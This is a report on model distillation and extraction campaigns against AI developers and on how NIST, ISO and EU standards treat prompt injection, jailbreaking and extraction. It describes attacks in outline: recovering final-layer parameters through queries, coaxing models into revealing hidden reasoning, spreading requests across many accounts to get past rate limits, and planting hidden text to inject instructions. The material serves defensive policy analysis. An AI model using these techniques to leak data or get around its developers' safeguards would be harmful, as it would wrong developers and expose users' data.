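Weight theft is easier to define than distillation. Customers should never receive the weights, so any copy the developer didn't approve is clearly unauthorised, but no such rule separates the answers a distiller collects from those other customers receive. The developer can encrypt the weights, restrict which employees and machines may read them, and raise an alarm when an unusually large transfer leaves the network. A skilled intruder or a dishonest employee can still defeat these safeguards, but an assessor can check them and customers don't notice them.

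Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that queries can sometimes recover a model's actual parameters. A language model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the scores follow a pattern that reveals the list's length and, with enough queries, the contents of the layer. For less than $20, the researchers recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, apart from a mathematical ambiguity. They also found the length of the internal list in GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

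OpenAI and Google then restricted their APIs to make the attack harder. They could do this because the attack needed detailed scores that most customers never use. A single layer is a small part of a model and isn't enough to run a working copy.

Someone who distils a model copies its behaviour rather than its parameters, and needs only the text of its answers. As Zhou and colleagues explain, a provider's interface determines whether outsiders see only text or also scores, response times and other signals. A provider can remove many of these additional signals, but not the text, because that is the product it sells.

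Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, which gives attackers something else to extract. Developers often show customers only a summary. The full reasoning is valuable for training because it shows a method as well as a result. An attacker who manipulates a model into revealing it is also jailbreaking the model, since the developer configured it to withhold that text.

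### What developers have reported

OpenAI has warned about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it told US lawmakers that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that Google also described a rise in distillation attacks in late 2025 but did not name those responsible. One attack on Google's Gemini involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

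The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies. An exchange is one request and its reply. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme so that the grades could be used to train another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

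Later figures were much larger. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba, which used them to help train its Qwen models. Each of Alibaba's requests included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering.

Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude, presenting Claude's answers as their own models' work, and keeping exchanges for training. The forwarded material included working passwords and internal company documents. Extraction can therefore harm people other than the developer whose model is copied. For example, a retailer that rented a model from such a supplier could expose its customers' emails to a company it had never dealt with.

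OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign, under way by the first week of July, to extract protected reasoning. The operators manipulated the model through its normal interface, without breaking OpenAI's encryption, compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations.

The US government made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) in a joint September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026). The agencies say that these companies have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of how they develop AI.

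### Replies and doubts

When TechInformed reported Anthropic's February allegations, none of the three accused companies had responded publicly. The Chinese embassy called the White House's version of the charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that, after the September advisory, China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. These replies reject the accusation in general terms without addressing the account records Anthropic relies on.

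Outsiders cannot check those records either. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, infrastructure indicators and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies in the industry confirmed some of the findings. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is mostly private, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic also supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for doing so.

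The government advisory is not fully independent support, because it draws partly on disclosures by the industry. It also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those models came out in August and September 2025, months after the first release of R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but as written this part of the list can't be right. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction, and only infer that the Chinese government probably knew.

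It is also unclear how much the companies gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the number of exchanges a crude measure of impact, because training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole. Large-scale unauthorised use of American models almost certainly took place, but there is much weaker support for the claim that it is the core of Chinese AI development.

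### Why limits on each account miss a large campaign

The most common control is a rate limit, a cap on how many requests a user can make in a given time. Dividing the reported exchanges by the number of accounts shows why this may not catch a distiller. The figures for Alibaba's six-week campaign come from a letter Anthropic sent to US lawmakers, as described in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). The other figures come from Anthropic's publications.

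| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (reported February 2026) | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 | Period not given |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,152 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 857 | 857 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests over 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
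| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 267 | 13 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction over 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,823 | 282 |

The totals are approximate, and the daily averages assume that every account was active throughout. If Anthropic banned an account after two days, that account's daily use would have been much higher than the average in the table. Even so, many of these accounts probably looked like ordinary customers. A programmer using a coding agent can easily make hundreds of requests a day, because the agent sends a new one at almost every step.

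If Anthropic had limited every account to 100 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed 6,400 active accounts at a time to collect 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days. It used more than 25,000 accounts in all. A limit of 20 requests a day would have raised the number needed to 32,000, but would also have made the service useless to most programmers.

OWASP's *Input threats* therefore recommends a second limit on total use across all accounts. It acknowledges that lower limits can make a service worse for its users, and that some systems, such as emergency dispatch, may need exemptions. For a large developer, a strict total limit would turn away paying customers whenever demand exceeded it.

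The total number of questions across all accounts is more useful to the retailer as an alarm. If its assistant normally answers 2,000 questions a day, a rival who collects 20,000 answers over 50 days adds 400 a day, or 20%. That increase would be noticeable even if the rival split the questions among 40 accounts, with only ten a day from each. Rate limits make extraction slower and more expensive, and the delay gives the provider more time to notice it.

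### Identity checks and detection across accounts

Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts. Anthropic requires some users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and bans those who don't. It has also tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had often exploited.

These checks are hard to enforce because a market exists to defeat them. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so intermediaries there supply foreign phone numbers, payment services and fake identity documents to anyone who wants access. According to Uren, some agents travel to low-income countries to recruit people to complete verification in person. The customers include students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies, and some pay 70 to 90% less than the official price. When Anthropic banned accounts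 in the campaigns it reported in February, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

Identity checks slow extraction without preventing it. They also require honest users to hand over personal documents, and people without the right documents may lose access. A retailer can instead let anyone ask a few questions but require an order number for more. This adds little work for genuine customers and forces a rival to buy something for every account.

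Detection across accounts addresses the weakness of limits on individual accounts more directly. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing are further clues. Semafor reports that OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to look for users who score the model's answers, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data.

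Distillers hide by mixing their requests with other people's. One proxy network, which relays requests to make their origin hard to trace, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together.

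Honest customers can also match these patterns. A company testing its own assistant may send thousands of similar prompts and score every answer. Detection across accounts also requires the provider to compare different customers' activity, which somewhat reduces their privacy. It finds copying only after some has taken place, although a ban can then limit how much more the distiller collects.

None of these measures stops a company from training on conversations that other people have already had with the model, because the company never needs to open an account. Some proxy services save their users' conversations with Claude and sell them, often without the users' knowledge, and Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts for training. Martindale considers this trade the harder problem because direct attacks may be comparatively easy to stop.

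### Giving away less

A provider can prevent some kinds of model extraction by withholding the information those attacks need. Hiding token scores, for example, blocks the best-known method of extracting a model's parameters, but developers can then no longer use those scores to judge how confident the model is.

Hiding a model's reasoning reduces what a distiller can learn. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reported an experiment in which Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained only on summaries scored 71.8%. It is hard to judge how much protection the summaries gave without knowing the student's score before training, and the student trained on them may still be a commercially useful copy.

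Attackers responded by trying to recover the hidden text. Anthropic's system gives developers a coded reference to Claude's reasoning, so a conversation can continue without displaying the reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek found that they could carry these references into new sessions and get Claude to write it out. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from editing the part of a conversation before the reasoning. Some developers had to change their software as a result.

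Anthropic also runs classifiers that look for attempts to extract reasoning. 许 gives their false positive rate as below 0.1%. If that rate applies to each request, a million honest requests could produce up to 1,000 wrongful blocks. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests when the safeguard's error rate is this low, to make repeated attempts cost attackers money, but the few customers it blocks by mistake also pay for requests that got no answer.

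The early results are good. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. OpenAI reported a similar improvement in November. In its internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

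However, large attackers can work with low success rates. Anthropic describes a company that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. At a success rate of 0.2%, that search would find about 24 working techniques. A 90% cut could also leave a distiller with plenty of material. Applied evenly to the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, it would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as in all three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. Anthropic can also measure only the harvesting it detects.

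These defences protect hidden reasoning far better than they protect ordinary answers. The rival who wants to copy the retailer's assistant can still save its replies about late parcels, because customers need to see those replies.

### Altering the answers

The US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. SecureWorld explains that a provider might make the answers less useful for training by reducing the depth of the reasoning, varying the style or giving a different but still correct line of reasoning. The provider would not tell the account holder, because a distiller who knew about the change could switch to another account.

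Giving suspected copiers worse answers slows copying by making each answer less useful, and it may work even when the provider isn't certain enough to ban an account. But a provider that wrongly suspects an honest company will give it worse answers at full price, and the company may never find out. This conflicts with what Zhou and colleagues call service integrity, the principle that customers get the model they contracted for. SecureWorld points out that any heavy user who has read the advisory may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers.

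Auditors should be especially wary of altered answers. A tester who sends thousands of similar prompts and scores the replies behaves much like a distiller, so the test could measure a degraded model. The agencies want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of any changes, but a provider can do this only if it knows who they are. An auditor should register the test accounts in advance and get written confirmation that the provider will not alter the answers those accounts receive.

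### Proving that someone copied a model

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. A student model trained on enough watermarked text may pick up the pattern, and the original developer can test a suspected copy for it. A fingerprint is an unusual behaviour, such as a particular answer to a strange question, that the original model and its copies share but an independent model is unlikely to have.

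Both methods can help prove copying, but neither prevents it. A distiller can weaken a watermark by having another model rewrite the answers. A match can also be innocent, because text from popular models is all over the internet and any developer may have collected some of it. Watermarks have little effect on honest users if the quality of the text doesn't suffer, although they also mark any model output those users publish.

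Terms of service that clearly ban training competing models give a provider grounds to close an account or sue, and may deter companies with a reputation to protect. Anthropic says the campaigns it reported in February violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. A ban has little effect on someone who signs up under a false name, and a company that buys transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted the terms. A broad ban can also discourage legitimate research. The retailer can add a ban to its own terms at almost no cost, but to enforce the ban in court, it would need to identify the rival and show where the training data came from.

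Sharing information helps providers detect extraction. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one provider's discovery may expose several campaigns elsewhere. Sharing also matters because distillers move to easier targets. When Claude Fable's safeguards hindered Zhipu's attempts to extract hacking skills, Zhipu gave up and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. But SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not specify who would organise the exchange among competitors, or what legal protection the participants would need. Honest customers could lose some privacy if providers shared their account details too.

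### How classification hides the loss

OWASP's Top 10 places extraction under Unbounded Consumption, a category concerned with computing costs, but a distiller who pays for every query may look like a valuable customer. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful revenue" by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. A risk register that measured only computing costs would have recorded that traffic as a gain.

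Classifying extraction as a general confidentiality risk causes a different problem. Confidentiality controls address unauthorized access to information, but distillers are allowed to see a model's ordinary answers, and the loss comes from how they use those answers together. The controls do fit hidden reasoning, which distillers aren't allowed to see, although a conventional checklist might still have missed the campaign against OpenAI, in which nobody broke any encryption or entered a database.

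OWASP's guide to input threats is more helpful here than its Top 10 because it lists model exfiltration separately from resource exhaustion. A company could also list it separately in its own risk register, naming the model's behaviour as the asset and estimating what a competitor would save by copying it. Someone who understands the product's commercial value should make that estimate. A rival that copied the retailer's model may learn little it couldn't find on the retailer's help pages. The retailer could then reasonably accept the risk and spend its money on defending against prompt injection.

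### Security attack, breach of terms or ordinary competition?

The US agencies treat distillation campaigns as hostile activity and describe them using MITRE ATLAS techniques. Much of the reported conduct supports this view. Proxy services opened accounts with stolen cards and login details, and distillers manipulated models into revealing reasoning that the developers had hidden. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, argues that distillation is also a national security concern because it lets Chinese developers lock in gains just as AI may be about to speed up its own development. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help its users achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

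The argument for treating distillation as a breach of terms is that providers sell access to the public. A company that opens an account honestly, pays for it and trains on the answers violates the terms without breaking into the provider's systems. Whether it also breaks the law is uncertain. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, takes Anthropic to be claiming in effect that distillation by a competitor is illegal, and questions that claim. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called distillation a technical problem, which suggests that he expects engineers to do more about it than courts.

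Others see some distillation as normal competition. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that developers routinely distil their own models, and that companies and open-source groups also distil other people's for legitimate work. Fortune (2026) asked where "industry standard practice" begins. CyberScoop also notes that authors, artists and media organisations are suing the American developers for allegedly training on copyrighted work without permission. If those developers defend this training as learning from published work, they will find it awkward to object to any learning from their own.

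"Distillation" covers conduct too varied for a single label. Paying for access with a stolen card is fraud, whatever the buyer does with the model's answers. Secretly forwarding customers' data wrongs those customers even if the training is lawful. Buying saved conversations from a reseller may not breach any agreement with the developer, but it may violate the privacy of the people who wrote them. Training on answers from an honestly opened account is mainly a contract issue.

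Governments may find it hard to act on any of these views. Uren reports that the US considered adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. He expects the market in unauthorised access to survive anything short of an outright ban. An organisation managing AI risk can act without settling the legal question, because a retailer loses the same business to a copied assistant whether a court would call the copying theft, breach of contract or fair competition.

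## How are standards bodies revising their frameworks and control catalogues?

Standards bodies are trying to give companies a basis for controls against prompt injection, jailbreaking and model extraction, but by early December 2026 they had produced mostly drafts, outlines and plans. NIST, which has the largest programme, is rewriting its attack taxonomy and its risk framework, preparing guidance on incidents, and adapting the SP 800-53 catalogue to AI. The work on SP 800-53 could help the retailer most because it covers controls that an assessor can check, but as of 20 October NIST had not published even a draft overlay for language models or agents.

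### How an overlay works

An overlay adapts an existing control catalogue to one kind of system. It selects the controls that matter for that system, fills in blanks that the catalogue leaves to each organisation, rewords requirements that don't fit, and adds advice for the people who implement the controls. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes all of these options for SP 800-53.

An overlay for AI assistants could fill in the blank in SI-10, the control on input validation, with "all text that reaches the model, including emails and web pages". SI-10 would then cover the fraudster's email at every company that used the overlay, even if nobody there had heard of prompt injection. But SI-10 would still have no criterion for a valid email, so the overlay would also have to change the requirement or attach a test to it.

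NIST proposed its overlays in a concept paper on 14 August 2025. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, people at an earlier workshop wanted practical guidance based on existing frameworks. The paper set out five use cases: generative AI such as language-model assistants, predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify), single agents, groups of agents working together, and the work of AI developers.

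Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) explained the method to a public audience that September in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*. They choose a use case, assess its risks, and select and tailor controls for each risk. An organisation then compares the result with the controls it already has. Their list of generative AI risks included direct and indirect prompt injection, but not jailbreaking or model extraction by name.

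They also described the generative AI use case as serving internal users, who might ask a model to summarise documents or analyse data. This fits the retailer's employee who asks for a summary of the day's mail. The planned examples also include models that read outside web pages. The use case doesn't obviously fit the public chat window, where a customer might attempt a jailbreak or a rival might collect answers.

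The overlay for developers may be more likely to cover jailbreaking, because NIST plans to connect it to its draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. But the stated aim of the overlay series is to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a successful jailbreak can leave all three intact.

### The outline for predictive AI

The most detailed sample so far is an annotated outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. It covers predictive AI and uses two examples, forecasting when machinery will fail and screening job applications. NIST worked out entries for 11 controls and named another 48 that it might include. In each entry, NIST states whether the control is already in the moderate baseline, when in the system's life it applies, what NIST assumes and what the overlay changes. NIST also cites the relevant attacks by their identifiers in the taxonomy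 by Vassilev and colleagues.

NIST assumes that the organisation has a working security programme and has already implemented the moderate baseline, which contains close to 300 controls and enhancements. That is reasonable for a federal agency, but a mid-sized retailer may never have adopted the baseline. An overlay that lists only the additions would then depend on controls the retailer doesn't have. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives and said it would revisit the assumption.

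Six of the 11 worked controls are outside the moderate baseline, so the overlay would add to what a typical organisation has to do. The 48 candidates include penetration testing, which the moderate baseline also leaves out.

The changes to the controls are slight. None of the 11 entries alters the wording of a requirement. Ten only add to the discussion, the explanatory text that accompanies a control. The other, on vulnerability scanning, also fills in part of a blank in the control: the organisation should scan when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals it still chooses for itself. NIST described the entries as illustrations and invited proposals for new controls, so later drafts may change more.

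None of the sample entries cites prompt injection, probably because predictive systems don't usually follow written instructions. But the job-screening example closely resembles David C's case of a CV with hidden text. If the employer's screening tool is built on a language model, an applicant can try to inject instructions into it, even if the employer calls it predictive. In that case the employer would also need the overlay for generative AI, and NIST says organisations can combine overlays when they use several kinds of AI.

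The outline's entry for SI-3(8), on detecting unauthorised commands, would cause trouble if NIST copied it into that overlay. It recommends checking incoming data for system commands much as software identifies SQL injection. This makes sense for a sensor reading or a form, but applying it to an email to an assistant repeats the comparison that David C warned against. The entry's point that a failed command still matters, because the attacker can learn from the response, also applies well to the overlay.

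Model extraction gets more attention. Three of the 11 entries cite its identifier:

- SC-5(3), on detecting denial of service, mentions "uncontrolled queries" and recommends watching for activity outside normal limits.
- SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, aims to stop details of the deployed model from leaking out through ordinary use of the application.
- SI-4(2), on automated monitoring, looks for unusual patterns in the model's responses that may show someone is extracting information about it.

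SC-7(10) improves on the controls for stored files and networks because it addresses leaks through a model's normal use. But NIST's suggested tests for it are meant to detect attackers who feed in data to extract the model's training data. They would miss a rival who asks ordinary questions about parcels and saves the answers. The monitoring controls could catch this rival only if the retailer compared activity across accounts, which the entries don't mention.

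The most promising entry is SA-15(1), on quality metrics. In it, NIST suggests that organisations set benchmarks for resilience against known types of attack, and expects no one to deploy a model that misses them. If the generative AI overlay had a similar entry, the retailer would have to decide before testing its assistant what attack success rate would stop the launch. NIST would leave the number to the retailer, and a benchmark of known attacks is weak evidence of resilience against an attacker who adapts. An assessor could still ask to see the number and the test result, which is more than any of the main frameworks now offers.

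### A late schedule and a new name

NIST intended to publish drafts of the general introduction and the predictive AI overlay by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended on 30 June. Overlays for generative AI, developers and agents were to follow in that order, and NIST hoped to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. On 20 October the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the concept paper and the January outline.

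Starting with predictive AI lets NIST test its format on better-understood systems, but it leaves agents, which can do the most damage when an injection succeeds, until last. NIST has been gathering opinions on agents separately. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive replies to a NIST request for information on topics including indirect prompt injection.

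The October update also renamed the project from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS (Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems). An executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST did not change its earlier publications.

The renamed overlays still cover ordinary systems, such as a program that predicts when a pump will break. But the new name makes these documents harder to search, because "SI" can now mean either super intelligence or, as in SI-10, the System and Information Integrity family in SP 800-53.

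### The new taxonomy and risk framework

On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft of SP 2400-102e2026, the next edition of its attack taxonomy, with comments due by 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and has an index for these attacks alongside the general one.

The overlays make the taxonomy's index more important than an index usually is. Work on an overlay begins with matching attacks in the taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53, and each overlay entry has a field for the attack's identifier. Jailbreaking had no identifier in the 2025 edition, so an overlay could cover every item in that edition's index and still omit jailbreaking. Giving jailbreaking its own identifier would therefore have a large practical effect, even though the change is small.

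The focus on agents should help most with indirect prompt injection, since agents read a lot of text written by strangers and can act on it. An index that distinguished an injection that corrupts a summary from one that sends out customer records would also let suppliers say more precisely what they had tested. The focus on agents should help less with model extraction, where the attacker only collects the model's answers.

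Vassilev and colleagues intend the taxonomy to give other standards and practice guides a common language. It provides definitions and describes mitigations, which those other documents can turn into requirements. The overlays don't yet reflect the taxonomy's latest draft. Their project page of 20 October listed the 2025 edition as their source, and NIST released the draft of its successor less than three weeks later.

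On 9 December, a month after the taxonomy, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the planned successor to AI RMF 1.0, and asked for comments. The draft came well before NIST's 2028 deadline for a formal review. The announcement's graphic shows the same four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so companies that organised their work around the first edition can probably keep the basic structure.

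For the three attacks, Measure 2.7 is the most important part of the framework to follow because it ties the security evaluation to risks already mapped. If the final text keeps that link, a short list of attacks that every organisation must at least consider would compensate for that limitation without dictating any technology.

### When is a prompt injection an incident?

In October the US government published its first detailed advice on AI agents that get out of control. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them.

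The three agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the actions. In a footnote, the agencies count actions that result from an adversarial prompt injection as instructed, so they do not treat them as "the primary cause" of a control incident.

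Suppose the retailer's assistant sends 500 order records to an outside address. If it did so on its own initiative, perhaps because it misjudged how to finish a task, the retailer has had a control incident, but the same leak doesn't count as one if the assistant was following white text in the fraudster's email.

The injected version still fits at least one definition. A second footnote quotes the existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers anything that jeopardises the confidentiality of information without lawful authority. It also covers violations of security policies, which would probably include a fraudulent refund. The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's computers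 without being told to.

The two are worth separating because an agent that exceeds its task unprompted may need retraining or closer supervision, while one that followed an outsider's instructions needs better protection from outside text. But nobody knows the cause when an incident is first detected. Investigators have to find out what the agent read, and the instruction may have been on a web page that has since changed. A company that used the new definition to decide whether to open a case would need the investigation's findings before it could begin investigating, so it would do better to respond to the leak first and classify it later.

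In a mixed case, planted text might tell an agent to fetch a file, and the agent might then look for a password nobody had mentioned to open it. Under the "primary cause" wording, readers could disagree about which part of this the attacker directed.

The definition of a near-miss has the same limit, because it covers only events that could have become control incidents. It excludes an injection that the assistant narrowly resisted, but the retailer should still record it as an early warning.

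Jailbreaking and model extraction fit the definition even less well. A user who jailbreaks a model directs it to produce the forbidden content, and a model that answers questions from someone trying to distill it is doing what its operator intended.

The practices are more useful against prompt injection than the definition suggests. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access they need, restricting their network connections to an approved list where possible, and building a way to stop them quickly. An approved list stops the assistant from sending records to the fraudster, whether or not it was instructed to send them. The agencies also recommend having both people and AI systems attack these controls before anyone relies on them. They tie many of the practices to outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so assessors have a familiar place to record them. They advise each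 organisation to set its own severity criteria and leave a common severity score to future work.

### Who responds to which attack?

NIST is also revising its general advice on incidents. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the publication of IR 8621 on 2 November, a report on a May meeting with more than 400 participants. The report identifies remaining work, including an update to SP 800-61, NIST's guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. NIST also wants to clarify how developers, deployers and users should coordinate, which is the problem the retailer and its supplier have with jailbreaks.

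At the meeting, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed dividing incidents into two categories. The first covers attacks on AI, such as prompt injection and model theft. The second covers harm caused by the use or failure of AI, such as a model helping a criminal create a biological weapon. Many people who jailbreak the most capable models want this kind of help. NIST plans separate work on each category.

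Prompt injection has a clear place in this scheme. Jailbreaking now has one too, under misuse, although the scheme doesn't use the term. Model extraction falls under two categories. Model theft belongs to the first, but Raunak and Cihon put distillation in the second when someone uses it to train an uncensored model.

A rival who distils the retailer's assistant to save money may fit neither category. The working definition of an attack requires that someone jeopardise the system "without lawful authority", but the rival has an ordinary account. The second workstream concentrates on national security and public safety, which copying the assistant doesn't threaten. The retailer would have to write its own plan for this case, starting with who may suspend the accounts and who decides whether to call a lawyer.

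### The Cyber AI Profile

A profile applies a general framework to one subject. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), usually called the Cyber AI Profile, is organised around the outcomes in version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework. It covers three areas: securing a company's own AI, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first directly concerns the attacks discussed here.

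NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025 and discussed it at the same January workshop as the overlay outline. When NIST reported on the discussion, it had more than 1,400 comments to work through before issuing the next version, the initial public draft. The profile was still a draft in August 2026, when Megas, Patrick and Snyder published their *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1*.

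Workshop participants asked NIST to avoid guidelines that are too specific, because these would soon go out of date, but they also wanted practical resources for carrying out the advice, especially for small organisations. They described testing AI systems as a common difficulty. NIST's full report on the workshop includes both the stability of the profile over time and ideas for specific guidance among its themes.

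One way to satisfy both requests is to keep the profile general and put the detail in the overlays. A company would use the profile to decide that it must manage its AI systems' permissions, and the overlay to find out which control to apply and how. This works only once both the profile and the overlays exist. Until then, the profile mainly refers a company from AI risks to cybersecurity outcomes it may already know.

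### International and European standards

ISO/IEC 27090, the international counterpart to much of this work, covers security threats to AI systems. A draft went to a vote of national standards bodies in 2025. Like ISO/IEC 23894, it is only guidance, but it could fill part of the gap that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves on the three attacks. An auditor who thought the retailer's risk assessment was too thin could cite it on the threats the assessment had missed.

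The European Union's harmonised standards would have more legal force. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, including one on the cybersecurity that Article 15 requires. Once the Commission has accepted such a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The first of the new drafts went out for public comment in October 2025 and dealt with quality management.

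The cybersecurity standard is the one that could define an "appropriate" level of protection under Article 15. If it specified test conditions, such as whether the attackers must know the defences, a provider of recruitment software could no longer satisfy an assessor by testing with twenty old prompts. The standard would not bind the retailer, whose assistant is probably not a high-risk system, but the retailer could copy its tests into a contract.

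### What NIST's revisions add

The table sorts NIST's current work by what it contributes on the three attacks.

| Revision | Status | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| COSIS overlays | Outline for predictive AI, January 2026 | Extra controls and advice, some relevant to model extraction; a place for a release benchmark |
| SP 2400-102e2026 | Draft, 9 November 2026 | Definitions, mitigations and an index of attacks on agents |
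| SI RMF 2.0 | Draft, 9 December 2026 | A successor to AI RMF 1.0 with the same four functions |
| *Key Practices* (with NSA and CISA) | Published October 2026 | Controls on agents' access; a definition of incidents that leaves out prompt injection |
| IR 8621 | Published 2 November 2026 | Findings and plans for later guidance |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | References from AI risks to existing cybersecurity outcomes |

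Standards bodies have made the most progress on definitions, and several of their controls would limit the damage from a misled agent. Their guidance on testing is the weakest. The October practices call for red-teaming and the January outline suggests benchmarks, but neither specifies how many attempts to make or what result is good enough.

### Should AI have its own catalogue?

NIST is relying on familiar controls. Pillitteri and Vassilev argue that the controls for AI will largely resemble those for any other software, that many organisations already use SP 800-53, and that assessors can keep using its companion guide, SP 800-53A. Security managers seem to agree. In slides for the January workshop, NIST (2026) reported that they were already busy and did not want existing work redone.

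This is a strong practical argument. An agency organises its staff, software and contracts around the catalogue's control numbers. When NIST adds a note to AC-6 that least privilege also applies to AI agents, as the January outline does, the note can reach thousands of systems at their next assessment. A separate AI catalogue would need new training and assessors, and busy organisations might not use it. Many of the failures at Cline and Meta were also conventional, and existing controls suit weight theft well.

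The model itself is less like other software. SP 800-53 has no control on how reliably a system ignores instructions in the material it reads, because ordinary programs don't have this problem. Keeping a control's familiar name may also lead assessors to keep using their old tests. An assessor who has checked SI-10 for ten years by typing letters into number fields may continue to do so even after a paragraph is added to the control's discussion. Jailbreaking fits the catalogue worst, because the people it harms are usually outside the organization.

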